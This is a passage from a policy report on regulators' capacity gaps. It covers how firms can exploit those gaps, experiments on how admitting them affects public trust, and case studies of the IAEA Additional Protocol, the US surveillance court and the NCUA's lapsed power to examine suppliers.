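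A random schedule may be hard to run because, as Zou points out, particle monitoring requires people to collect filters and send them to a laboratory, which is difficult to arrange at short notice. If the EPA drew up random dates in advance, local governments might pass them on to polluters. Local governments also operate many of the monitors, so they can exploit a schedule themselves. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs that officials had switched them off when they expected bad air, and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. Continuous sensors don't need a schedule, but somebody still has to check that they are on.

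Regulators can also check later what they could not check at the time. Bens suggested that when SEC staff return from a shutdown, they should review the trades made during it. If insiders expected that review, closing the SEC for a month would not make them feel much safer. Later checks work for share trades because trades leave a record, but they do not work for smoke that nobody measured.

Some exploitable details are impossible to hide. Anyone could read in the Online Safety Act that it did not cover images a chatbot makes for a single user, so Ofcom revealed nothing new by admitting that it could not investigate them. But outsiders may not know that a regulator lacks a particular test. In that case, the regulator can publish the general problem and describe the specific weakness to legislators in private.

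General admissions of a shortage are hardest to separate from ones a firm can exploit when a regulator oversees only a few firms. A statement that the FAA has too few engineers is general, but the same statement about its Boeing office lets Boeing work out how much of its own work will escape review. An AI safety institute that tests models from a handful of companies would have to be careful about what it discloses for the same reason.

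## What admissions do to public trust

A regulator may keep quiet about a capacity gap because it worries about how the public will react, as well as the firms it oversees. If people learn that nobody has properly checked the drugs they take or the aircraft they board, they may lose faith in the regulator, and perhaps in the drugs and aircraft too. Experiments partly support this worry, but they also show that an admission can lower one kind of trust without lowering another.

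### Trust in what?

An admission can change how much people trust the admission itself, the oversight body, and the technology. Suppose a car safety agency announces that it has no software engineers. Most people would probably believe it, because agencies rarely admit to failings they don't have. They might think less of the agency's competence and a little more of its honesty. They might also become warier of electronic throttles, even though the announcement contains no new information about them.

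In a talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill said that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim," rather than more trust. In a lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she gave two examples of people who got it wrong. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff, who stole their money, and some parents mistrusted the MMR vaccine and left their children exposed to measles. Polls that track whether trust is rising or falling don't measure whether respondents are right to trust or mistrust.

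On this view, a fall in trust after an admission may be a good result. Passengers who boarded a 737 MAX in 2018 relied on the FAA's approval of flight-control software that the agency's engineers did not fully understand. If the agency had recognised and announced this, some passengers would, with good reason, have trusted the approval less.

O'Neill judges any system for holding institutions to account by whether it makes them more trustworthy and whether it gives outsiders evidence they can use. She thinks many systems fail the second test because only experts can follow what they publish. She also points out that polls mostly showed trust declining over the same decades that accountability became stricter. The decline could have many causes, but it is a reason not to assume that disclosure builds trust. By her standard, "we have never tested this car's throttle" is a more useful admission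 than "we have limited resources", because a buyer can act on it.

### Admitting that a number is uncertain

Researchers have most often studied a mild kind of admission, in which an official body says its figures may be inaccurate. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 participants read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower.

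The researchers measured trust in the number separately from trust in its source. They reported differences as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number slightly (*d* = −0.15) and left trust in the source almost unchanged (−0.03). The vaguer sentence lowered trust more, in both the number (−0.55) and the source (−0.21).

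The team then tried the idea on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a story about unemployment saw the rate given as 3.9 percent, as "an estimated 3.9%", or with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent. Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure less certain but trusted it, and the statisticians behind it, about as much as the other readers did.

Later studies mostly found the same. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people about Covid-19 figures and found that giving a range may slightly lower trust in the figure but not in its source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the studies had found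 none individually.

These results are reassuring for anyone who wants to protect an agency's reputation, but they are less reassuring by O'Neill's standard. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave some people a range half as wide as the original and others a range twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. The researchers suggest that without context, people could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow. An admission about staffing could have the same problem, because few people could tell whether 40 privacy staff at the FTC was a lot without a comparison such as Britain's 500.

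### Which kinds of uncertainty do the most harm

In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) sorted 48 experiments by the kind of uncertainty that people read about. Most of the harm to credibility and belief appeared in experiments in which scientists contradicted one another, and they found no experiment in which such disagreement helped. Error ranges and probabilities had neutral or positive effects, a slightly more favorable result than van der Bles and colleagues found.

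*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), a newer analysis of 43 articles, also found that disagreement among experts had a small negative effect (*d* = −0.12). Admitting a gap in knowledge slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09). *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes a similar contrast in research on a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. People trusted a source less when half of the experts asserted the link and half denied it than when all agreed that the matter was uncertain.

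If this applies to regulators, a gap that officials dispute in public may reduce trust more than one they all acknowledge. In 2010, NHTSA officials and the Transportation Secretary contradicted each other about the agency's software expertise, so anyone following the story had to decide whom to believe.

### Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks

Trust in a public body can rise while trust in a product falls, as an experiment on Covid-19 vaccines found. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* summarises the experiment, which Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues published in 2021. More than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans, read different messages about a vaccine. Those who read an open account of its drawbacks were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance also made people less willing to take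 the vaccine, and it lowered their trust in the authorities and encouraged conspiracy theories.

Petersen argues that openness produces hesitancy based on reasons, which the authorities can answer. This is harder for a regulator that lacks the capacity to oversee a technology. A health authority that discloses a rare side effect can explain why the vaccine is still worth taking, but one that has been unable to check for side effects can't offer that explanation until it has checked.

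Openness also has to be accurate. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism, although the scientific consensus is that there is no link. Researchers showed 2,989 American adults the old wording, the new wording or neither. Those who read the new wording judged vaccines to be riskier, according to *Words matter*, published by CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. The University of Erfurt, which took part in the study, says the new wording also reduced people's willingness to be vaccinated and their trust in health authorities.

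By O'Neill's standard, people who came to trust the CDC less may have been right, since it had just misled them, but those who came to trust vaccines less were wrong. An oversight body that exaggerates a gap in its capacity to win a larger budget could lead the public to make a similar mistake and give up a safe product.

### When the regulator admits its own failure

The closest real case to a capacity disclosure comes from the Netherlands. The Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) had told banks to review complex interest-rate contracts and compensate the small and medium-sized businesses that had bought them. In December 2015 the AFM announced that the banks had made serious mistakes and that its own supervision of the review had not been rigorous enough. In June 2016 it issued a press release about an independent, very critical report on its work.

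Grimmelikhuijsen, De Vries and Zijlstra knew the press release was coming, so for *Breaking bad news without breaking trust* (2018) they surveyed members of the AFM's consumer panel five days before it and again two days after. The 564 people who answered both times rated the agency's competence, benevolence and integrity on a five-point scale. Before answering the second survey, some read the press release, some read one of three news articles, and a control group read nothing.

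Ratings of the AFM's competence fell by 0.26 points among those who read the press release, hardly more than the 0.22 in the control group. They fell by about 0.5 among those who read a news article. None of the texts significantly changed how honest or well-meaning people thought the AFM was.

The control group's ratings fell because many of its members had already seen the news. Competence ratings fell by 0.36 points among those who had seen it and by 0.07 among those who had not. This makes it less likely that the articles' effect came only from the artificial setting of a survey.

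Both groups were reading about the same disclosure, because the journalists wrote their articles partly from the press release. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a gap does less harm when the regulator discloses it than when the press does. In the release, the regulator apologised and described improvements, while the articles concentrated on what had gone wrong. One newspaper's headline called the affair a comedy of errors. Most people will read someone else's account of an admission rather than the regulator's own. Even on this panel, where about half the members invested in shares, only 15 percent said they had read the press release.

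The study has other limitations. The panel was 81 percent male, with an average age of 61, and one of the authors worked for the AFM. Each group had only about 112 people, too few to rule out a modest effect of the press release. The error was technical and did no visible harm to the general public. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues expect a worse reaction if, for example, patients die because an inspectorate failed to supervise a hospital.

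### "We did not have the resources"

A Danish experiment tested the excuse that an underfunded regulator is most likely to give. In *Damage control*, Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025) showed news stories about regulatory failures to a representative sample of 1,568 people. In one story, broccoli with too much pesticide poisoned people; in another, hackers leaked patients' data from an unsecured hospital server; and in a third, a bank overcharged customers because of a faulty IT system.

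Some stories contained no response from the regulator. In others, it declined to comment or gave one of four answers. In two of the answers, it admitted the problem and said either that it had acted within acceptable standards or that it lacked the resources to do better. In the other two, it accepted responsibility and either apologised or said it had assigned more staff. The table shows average trust in the regulator on a scale from 1 to 7.

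| Story | No response included | Declined to comment | Admitted the problem | Accepted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety | 3.92 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 4.03 |
| Data protection | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Finance | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.64 | 3.58 |

Accepting responsibility earned about half a point more trust than declining to comment, roughly a third of a standard deviation, but not significantly more than admitting the problem. The individual answers differed more. Saying that the agency had acted within acceptable standards earned more trust than declining to comment in the food and finance stories, and promising more staff did so in the data protection and finance stories. Neither citing a lack of resources nor apologizing earned significantly more trust than declining to comment in any of the stories.

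This is discouraging for a regulator that plans to mention its budget for the first time after an accident. People may take the explanation as an excuse, even if it is true. Promising extra staff is more effective, but a regulator often cannot do this by itself because it needs legislators to pay for them.

The experiment also shows how easily trust in a regulator can change without a change in its trustworthiness. Within each story the failure was the same, but average trust in the financial regulator ranged from 3.08 to 3.64 depending on what it said. An answer that defends the agency's conduct can win back trust without giving people any reason to expect better supervision.

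Openness in general seems to help regulators only modestly. *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, 2019) found that information about a regulator's decisions increased trust overall, but that the effect depended on what the agency regulated. Two experiments in *Latent transparency and trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin, 2020) did not produce the expected benefit. *Regulators as guardians of trust* (Grimmelikhuijsen, de Vries and Bouwman, 2023), a survey experiment with 5,303 people, measured trust in the regulated industries instead and found that information published by regulators had a modest positive effect, and only in some circumstances.

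### How far the results carry over

The many experiments on uncertain numbers probably understate the risk to public trust when a regulator admits it lacks capacity, and the few on regulatory failure are a better guide. A statistical office that gives a range for unemployment shows skill by measuring its own error, but a regulator that admits it cannot inspect software shows no such skill.

The effect on trust should also depend on what the body lacks. When the FAA wrote that the aviation industry had no method for assuring the safety of AI, it described something nobody could do, so the admission ought to do little harm to its reputation for competence, much like uncertainty that all experts share. NHTSA's lack of software engineers was more damaging because other organisations, such as NASA, had them. A body without legal powers can point out that only legislators can grant them, though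 the Danish results suggest that the public may not give it much credit for this. None of the experiments compared these gaps directly.

Prior beliefs may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiment on migration figures, people who favoured immigration and people who opposed it reacted to uncertainty in the same way. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, argue that people trust a source less when it states uncertainty about evidence that fits their existing beliefs. If that holds for regulators, an admission might reduce trust more among people who had assumed a technology was safe than among people who already doubted it.

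Most of these experiments recorded one reaction to one text, usually within minutes. Real oversight bodies can repeat an admission for years, as GAO has about the US government's accounts. Repetition might make a body seem reliably honest, or it might convince people that nobody intends to fix the problem. People might also stop noticing the admissions. The experiments cannot show which of these effects is most likely, and *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, calls for research on long-term effects.

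The studies cover vaccines, statistics, food, data protection and finance, and some of the most relevant ones were done in Denmark, where trust in government is high. AI safety institutes are also less familiar to the public than the Danish food regulator, whose smiley-face ratings hang in every restaurant. Many people have never heard of an AI safety institute, so an admission could be the first thing they learn about one.

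### Gaps that somebody else reveals

A regulator deciding whether to admit a gap in its capacity has to compare the effects of admitting it with the effects of saying nothing. Saying nothing doesn't reduce public trust if nobody discovers the gap, but if somebody does, the public learns about the gap and also that the regulator kept quiet or gave false reassurance.

Experiments on changing evidence suggest that earlier reassurance makes the loss of trust worse. In *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 800 people read a fictitious statement in which a health authority said a new Covid-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. When new evidence overturned the statement, the authority lost less trust if it had mentioned uncertainty at the start. The 2025 review describes a similar result from another team. Stating uncertainty about a vaccine's effectiveness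 did not necessarily lower trust at first, and trust in a government representative fell less when the vaccine worked less well than promised.

People's own accounts fit this pattern, although they are weaker evidence. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35 percent said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61 percent felt key information was missing. But people who already distrust vaccines may blame the authorities for doubts they would have had anyway.

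A simple calculation shows when silence is a good gamble for a body that cares only about its own reputation. It should speak if

loss of trust from admitting the gap < chance of exposure × loss of trust from exposure

If exposure would reduce trust three times as much as an admission would, silence preserves more trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. Some capacity gaps are well hidden, so a body may reasonably expect that its own won't be discovered. It should raise its estimate of the chance of exposure when many people know about the gap, or when an accident would bring in investigators who can demand documents. NHTSA's investigator probably did not expect his 2004 e-mail to Toyota to become public.

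The calculation leaves out the people who rely on the body in the meantime. A regulator reassures the public each time it approves an aircraft or a drug, even if it never comments on its own capacity. While it keeps a serious gap secret, passengers and patients continue to trust it, which O'Neill would call misplaced trust, and they bear the risk that an unchecked product will fail.

Some oversight bodies describe their limits only after others have begun to expose them. The chief judge of the US surveillance court made his statement in August 2013, two months after the first news stories based on Edward Snowden's leaks. By then the court, much like the regulators in the Danish experiment, was responding to a story that someone else had already made public.

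## When an admission leads to new powers of inspection

More staff would not have solved the surveillance court's problem, because they would have read the same government papers as the judges. An oversight body that lacks access or legal power needs somebody else to grant it. Governments granted it to international nuclear inspectors, who had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Congress gave the surveillance court outside advisers, but they could do little about the weakness its chief judge had described. The NCUA, the US credit union regulator, spent years asking to regain its power to examine technology suppliers, then said it might not need that power.

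### What nuclear inspectors could see before 1991

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all their nuclear material and let the IAEA inspect it. Until the 1990s the inspectors worked much like accountants. At each declared plant, they compared the operator's books with what they could count, weigh and sample:

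missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40. It should have 110 left. If inspectors measure 109.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for, and they work out whether measurement error could explain it. The IAEA assumes that a country needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium for a bomb. The method can catch a country that takes material from a declared plant, but not one that builds a bomb with uranium it never declared, because that uranium appears in none of the four figures.

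Inspectors on routine visits could go only to agreed points within the declared plants. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, they checked reactor fuel about twice a year and found the accounts in order. Iraq was hiding a weapons programme at the same centre, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes. The IAEA had the right to request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but had never done so to look for a secret site. It also had no regular supply of satellite images or intelligence to help it decide where to look.

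After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council removed these limits for Iraq alone. Resolution 687 of April 1991 put the IAEA's director general in charge of nuclear inspections there, and inspectors could go anywhere. In June they photographed lorries taking away uranium enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Inspectors found that Iraq had not declared the main activities behind a weapons programme, according to Mayhew (2023).

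That year Hans Blix, the director general, told the IAEA's board that to find secret activities in future, inspectors would need information about where to look, an undisputed right to go there at short notice, and the Security Council's support if a country refused. Training material from PNNL, a US government laboratory, describes a growing realisation that the IAEA "was not equipped to detect undeclared nuclear activities".

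### From Programme 93+2 to the Additional Protocol

The IAEA's board first relied on powers it already had, confirming in February 1992 that special inspections could cover undeclared sites. Samples from North Korea's reprocessing plant soon suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and satellite images showed two sites that might hold the waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and the IAEA could not force it to comply, despite having the legal right to inspect. The next month North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

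South Africa was a more encouraging case. In March 1993 it revealed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, and it opened its records and sites to inspectors. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations, traces the later reforms to the experience in all three countries.

In 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2, named for its two-year deadline to produce proposals before a major treaty conference in 1995. Its staff divided the proposals by legal authority. The IAEA could introduce some under its existing agreements, and in 1995 its inspectors began taking environmental samples at places they already visited. They wipe surfaces with cloths, and a laboratory looks for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, which can show what a plant has really been making.

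The other measures needed countries' consent. A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated them for about ten months, and the board approved the resulting Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997.

| | Older agreements | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What a country declares | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment |
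| Where inspectors can go | Agreed points in declared plants, or elsewhere by special inspection | Any building on a nuclear site, and other places where they have questions to resolve |
| Notice for the added access | None available | Usually 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting |
| Environmental samples | Places they already visited | Other locations that the IAEA chooses |

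The protocol lets inspectors use evidence beyond what a country prepares for them. To hide a laboratory, a government must not only omit it from its declaration but also keep particles off the walls, make its imports match other countries' export records, and explain any building that inspectors ask to enter.

Mayhew points out that delegates to a treaty conference in 1990 had already drafted recommendations for stronger safeguards, though they had not formally adopted them. The discovery in Iraq greatly accelerated this work but was not the only reason for the reform. The IAEA's admission came within months of the discovery, so their effects are hard to separate. But the protocol closely follows the first two of Blix's three conditions, so the IAEA's own account of what it lacked probably influenced which powers it received.

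### The price of a voluntary protocol

Countries with large nuclear industries, including Germany and Japan, worried that the protocol would be costly and expose commercial secrets. The negotiators therefore let a country restrict what inspectors see inside a sensitive building, as long as the inspectors could still answer their question. A country could also approve the model text and never sign a protocol of its own, so it had less reason to oppose the text.

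Even so, most countries joined. By December 2021, 152 had signed the protocol and 138 were applying it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Center adds that some ratified it to meet conditions other countries had set for nuclear trade. The protocol also led at least one country to disclose undeclared nuclear work. South Korea told the IAEA in 2004, months after the protocol took effect there, that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000.

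Some of the countries that inspectors most want to examine stay out. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 and applied it without ratifying it, but stopped in 2006. In several resolutions between 2006 and 2010, the Security Council demanded that Iran ratify it, but Iran did not comply with most of the resolutions' requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Iran applied the protocol again from 2016 under its nuclear deal with six world powers, then stopped in February 2021. Syria never signed a protocol. After Israel bombed a building there in 2007, Syria allowed IAEA inspectors a single visit. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor.

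The IAEA's yearly conclusions reflect this difference. If a country applies the protocol, the IAEA can conclude after a full evaluation that *all* nuclear material there stayed in peaceful use. Without the protocol, it vouches only for *declared* material. An AI safety institute that relies on companies' consent, as AISI does, can likewise vouch only for the models it receives.

### A court that had to take the government's word

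Congress set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to decide whether the government may spy on suspected foreign agents inside the United States. An FBI official swears to the facts in an application, a Justice Department lawyer submits it, and one of the court's federal judges decides whether to approve it. The target is not told, so nobody argues the other side. Later laws expanded the court's role. It began approving the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2006, and from 2008 it approved the rules for a programme that collects the messages of foreigners abroad.

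In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). On 15 August the *Washington Post* reported on a leaked internal audit that counted 2,776 violations of the rules in one year. The *Post* asked the court's chief judge, Reggie Walton, for comment. He wrote that the court was "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information that is provided" and did not "have the capacity to investigate issues of noncompliance" (EFF, a digital rights group, reproduces both remarks). The *Post* noted that the court had five lawyers to review reports of violations, according to WSWS (2013), a socialist news site.

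Walton did not ask for help. Infowarrior's *FISC Chief Judge*, a mailing-list copy of the *Post*'s article, quotes him as saying that in this respect the court was "in the same position as any other court". The comparison holds for the court's powers but less well for its circumstances. When somebody disobeys an ordinary court's order, the other party usually notices and complains. People under secret surveillance cannot do this, so the surveillance court normally learned of a violation only when the government reported it.

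Walton knew this from experience. In January 2009 the government told him that the NSA had been comparing each day's new phone records with a list of some 17,800 numbers. Nearly nine in ten of those numbers did not meet the court's required standard of suspicion. Walton then required the NSA to get the court's approval for almost every search of the records, and kept the restriction for about six months. The court could act firmly, but by then the violations had gone on for more than two years. A chapter by the law firm Alston & Bird is more favorable to the arrangement. It cites the 2009 orders as examples of how the court responds to violations, and describes the government's reporting to the court as timely and reliable.

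The judges did not approve everything they received. In July 2013, Walton (2013) described to the Senate Judiciary Committee how the court's lawyers question officials about draft applications. In October he followed up on the approval statistics, which critics often cited as evidence that the court was a rubber stamp. He reported that over three months, the court's questions had led to substantial changes in about 24 percent of the matters the government submitted. But judges still depend on the officials who wrote an application to answer questions about it.

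### What the leaks did and what the statement did

The USA FREEDOM Act, which became law on 2 June 2015, ended the bulk collection of phone records and required the government to review the court's important opinions for release. It also required the court to keep a panel of at least five outside advisers, known as amici curiae, or friends of the court. A judge must appoint an adviser when an application raises a "novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless the judge finds the appointment inappropriate.

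Most of this agenda existed before Walton's statement. On 24 July 2013 the House rejected a proposal to stop the bulk collection of phone records, by 217 votes to 205. On 1 August Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to create an advocate who would argue against the government in the court. On 9 August President Obama said that he too wanted an opposing voice there. Walton made his admission six days later, so it cannot have started any of these efforts.

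The admission did not redirect reform efforts either. Three weeks after the statement, the Congressional Research Service's *NSA Surveillance Leaks* (2013) explained that early bills focused mainly on limiting phone-records collection and publishing the court's opinions. Neither step would help the court find out whether the NSA was obeying it. EFF did use the admission to argue that officials had been wrong to call the court a strong check on surveillance, and this may have helped the case for reform. But people found it far more alarming to learn from the leaks that the government was collecting their phone records. An appeals court also helped end bulk collection by ruling in May 2015 that the law had never allowed it.

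The case for outside advisers was mostly that the court needed to hear opposing legal arguments. The court did not write an opinion on whether the phone-records programme was legal until 29 August 2013, two weeks after Walton's statement. By then its judges had approved the programme 33 times, according to emptywheel's *When Judge Reggie Walton Disappeared the FBI Director* (2014), a blog post drawing on a government privacy board's report. A lawyer on the other side might have forced the judges to explain their legal reasoning years earlier.

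The judiciary opposed a stronger version of the reform. The archived page *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* records that John Bates, a former chief judge of the surveillance court, wrote to Congress on the judiciary's behalf in January 2014 and twice more that year about the bill. He argued that a permanent advocate would slow routine cases and would not help the court establish the facts, because the advocate could neither talk to the target nor investigate independently. He preferred to let judges decide when they wanted help, and the Act largely followed this approach. Bates had a point about the advocate's limited ability to establish facts, but he did not propose another way for the court to check them.

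### What outside advisers could not fix

The advisers have been useful on questions of law and procedure. In 2018 three of them helped the court review the FBI's rules for searching messages collected under Section 702, which covers foreigners abroad. Those messages include many to and from Americans. The court found the rules inadequate, partly because agents did not have to record why they were searching for an American. An appeals court agreed in 2019, and the FBI changed the rules.

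A December 2019 report by the Justice Department's inspector general showed the limits of advisers. It examined four applications from 2016 and 2017 to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and found 17 significant errors or omissions. For example, the FBI did not tell the court that the CIA had approved Page as a contact from 2008 to 2013, or that Page had told the CIA about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer had altered an e-mail to say that Page was not a source. The department later conceded that at least two of the four applications were not justified.

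The court had not appointed an adviser in Page's case, and it probably had no duty to, because the applications depended on facts about one man. An adviser would also have received much the same application as the judge, with the same omissions. The inspector general found those omissions by reviewing more than a million documents and interviewing over 100 people.

Page's case was politically unusual, so the inspector general also looked at 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements, about 20 each on average. The department later judged only a handful of these problems important, but the court had not known about any of them.

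The court responded by ordering the FBI to explain how it would prevent such errors and appointing an outside adviser, David Kris, to assess the answer. In 2020 the Justice Department set up an office inside the FBI to audit its surveillance work. This came closer to filling the gap Walton had described, because auditors could compare an application with the FBI's files. But the office belonged to the FBI, which closed it in 2025 and gave its work to another division.

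Congress has been slower to deal with the facts behind applications. In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to give advisers a role in more cases and better access to documents, but the bill never became law. A 2024 law requires the court to have a lawyer look for weaknesses in applications to monitor Americans. That lawyer can spot a weak argument or an obvious contradiction, but still depends on what the government chooses to include.

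### The surveillance law in 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. McKinney (2026) celebrated the expiry on behalf of EFF in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, arguing that the programme routinely sweeps in Americans' messages and calls. Collection continued, however, because the law allows it until the certifications that set the programme's scope run out. The court approves these certifications each year. It had approved the latest in March, for one year, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) on the news site anoni.net.

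In November the attorney general and the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore and extend the law. Legislators were still arguing over whether to attach it to the annual defence bill and whether officials should need a warrant before searching the collected messages for information about an American. Goitein (2026) contends in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that the law has long let the government evade privacy protections.

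At present, the court mostly hears about improper searches afterwards, from the government. Under a warrant rule, a judge would see the reason for a search before it took place, although the facts would still come from the officials who wanted to carry it out. The expiry did not abolish the panel of advisers, because Congress had created it in a different part of the surveillance law.

### A power that lapsed in 2001

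US bank regulators can examine the companies that run banks' computer systems. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Third Party Risks and Credit Unions* (2024), Congress gave the NCUA a similar power over credit unions' suppliers in 1998 because computers might fail when the year changed to 2000. The power expired on 31 December 2001.

Since then, the NCUA has been able to examine a credit union but not the company that holds its data. It can inspect the books of suppliers that credit unions own or lend to, but those suppliers may reject its recommendations. The agency described the consequences to Congress in its 2024 *Cybersecurity and Credit Union System Resilience Report*. Credit unions reported 892 cyber incidents in eight months, and about 73 percent of them involved another company. Late in 2023, a ransomware attack on one supplier disrupted 60 small credit unions. Some credit unions had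 warned the agency that suppliers were neglecting basic precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, but the agency had no way to check.

These figures show that suppliers are a common source of trouble, but not how many incidents an examiner would have prevented. Market concentration may be a stronger argument for inspecting suppliers. Todd Harper, then the NCUA's chairman, wrote in American Banker that one supplier advertised having customers that held 90 percent of the credit union system's assets. If that supplier failed, many credit unions the NCUA had judged sound could stop working on the same day.

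GAO has backed the NCUA's request since 2015, and its 2025 report cited AI as another reason to grant it. The NCUA may be able to examine a credit union that uses AI to assess loans but not the company that built the system. GAO also found that the agency's guidance on managing the risks of such models was too limited, a problem the NCUA can correct without Congress.

### The industry's objections

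NAFCU, a credit union trade association, argued that the power was unnecessary and costly, and might not improve supervision. Its members had a financial interest, because credit unions pay for the NCUA through fees and insurance charges. Cost is still a reasonable objection, since a small credit union could end up paying for examinations of suppliers it does not use.

Opponents also proposed that bank regulators share their findings with the NCUA instead, since they already examine many of the suppliers that serve both banks and credit unions. If the regulators refused, Congress could order them to share. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Service Providers and Credit Unions* sets out this argument. Sharing would avoid duplicate examinations, but it would not cover a supplier that works only for credit unions.

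The NCUA publicly supported an earlier bill to restore the power, as Regulatory Report noted, but that bill stalled after a House committee approved it in May 2022. Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced a new bill in September 2026. According to FedScoop, the Defense Credit Union Council, a trade group, objected that Congress should first identify the specific gap and find out why existing powers were not enough. The first demand was weak because the NCUA had described the gap to Congress in detail two years earlier. By 2026, however, the agency's new position supported the second demand.

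### The NCUA changes its mind

President Trump dismissed Harper in April 2025. That December, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior US financial regulators that includes the NCUA's chairman, published its annual report. In earlier reports, the council had called on Congress to let both the NCUA and the housing finance regulator examine suppliers. In the new one, it requested this power only for the housing regulator. FSOC (2025) explained in an endnote that the NCUA "has determined that it may have sufficient authority" to monitor the risks through information-sharing agreements.

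The law had not changed, and the NCUA claimed less than it had once wanted. Monitoring a supplier through shared information is a much weaker power than entering its premises, demanding its records or ordering it to fix a fault. In 2024 the agency had complained that suppliers refused to give it information during attacks, and an agreement helps only if someone who has the information signs it. At the council's meeting that month, the NCUA's new chairman praised information sharing and promised to cut burdensome rules, but did not mention suppliers (NCUA (2025)).

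A change of leadership and policy therefore explains the reversal better than any change in the agency's capacity. The new leaders may have had better agreements, or Harper may have overstated the problem. But the agency did not show in the endnote how the agreements would cover suppliers that no other regulator examines.

In September 2026 an overheated data centre knocked 23 credit unions offline. Pape (2026) pointed out in *Overheated data center knocked 23 credit unions offline* that nine months earlier the NCUA had said it might no longer need the power to examine such a supplier. By the time of the outage the NCUA had a new chairman, Crews, who took office in August after the agency had briefly had no board members (Law360, *NCUA No Longer Leaderless As Crews Sworn In, Named Chair*).

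Meanwhile, the NCUA and the bank regulators have proposed joint guidance on the risks of using outside suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). In November they extended the comment period (Federal Reserve). Through guidance, the NCUA can tell credit unions to choose and monitor their suppliers carefully, but it cannot give itself the right to inspect those suppliers. Foster's bill will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

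### Why the outcomes differed

The failure to detect Iraq's weapons programme was as visible as any, and the easiest to connect to a missing power. Inspectors had certified the declared material at Tuwaitha, and a few months of unrestricted access then revealed the programme. Snowden's leaks were just as visible, but they exposed a programme that judges had approved, so the public debate was about what the law should allow. The FBI's errors matched Walton's admission more closely, but they came to light six years after it. A credit union's customers notice an outage, but it tends to be short and local and usually looks like the supplier's failure.

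Those who would face inspection could resist it in different ways. Governments that disliked the Additional Protocol could allow its adoption and then not sign it. The executive branch kept control of what the surveillance court saw, and the judiciary helped keep the advisers' role small. Credit unions, which exist in every state, only had to persuade enough legislators to leave the law as it was, and few voters have heard of the power they oppose.

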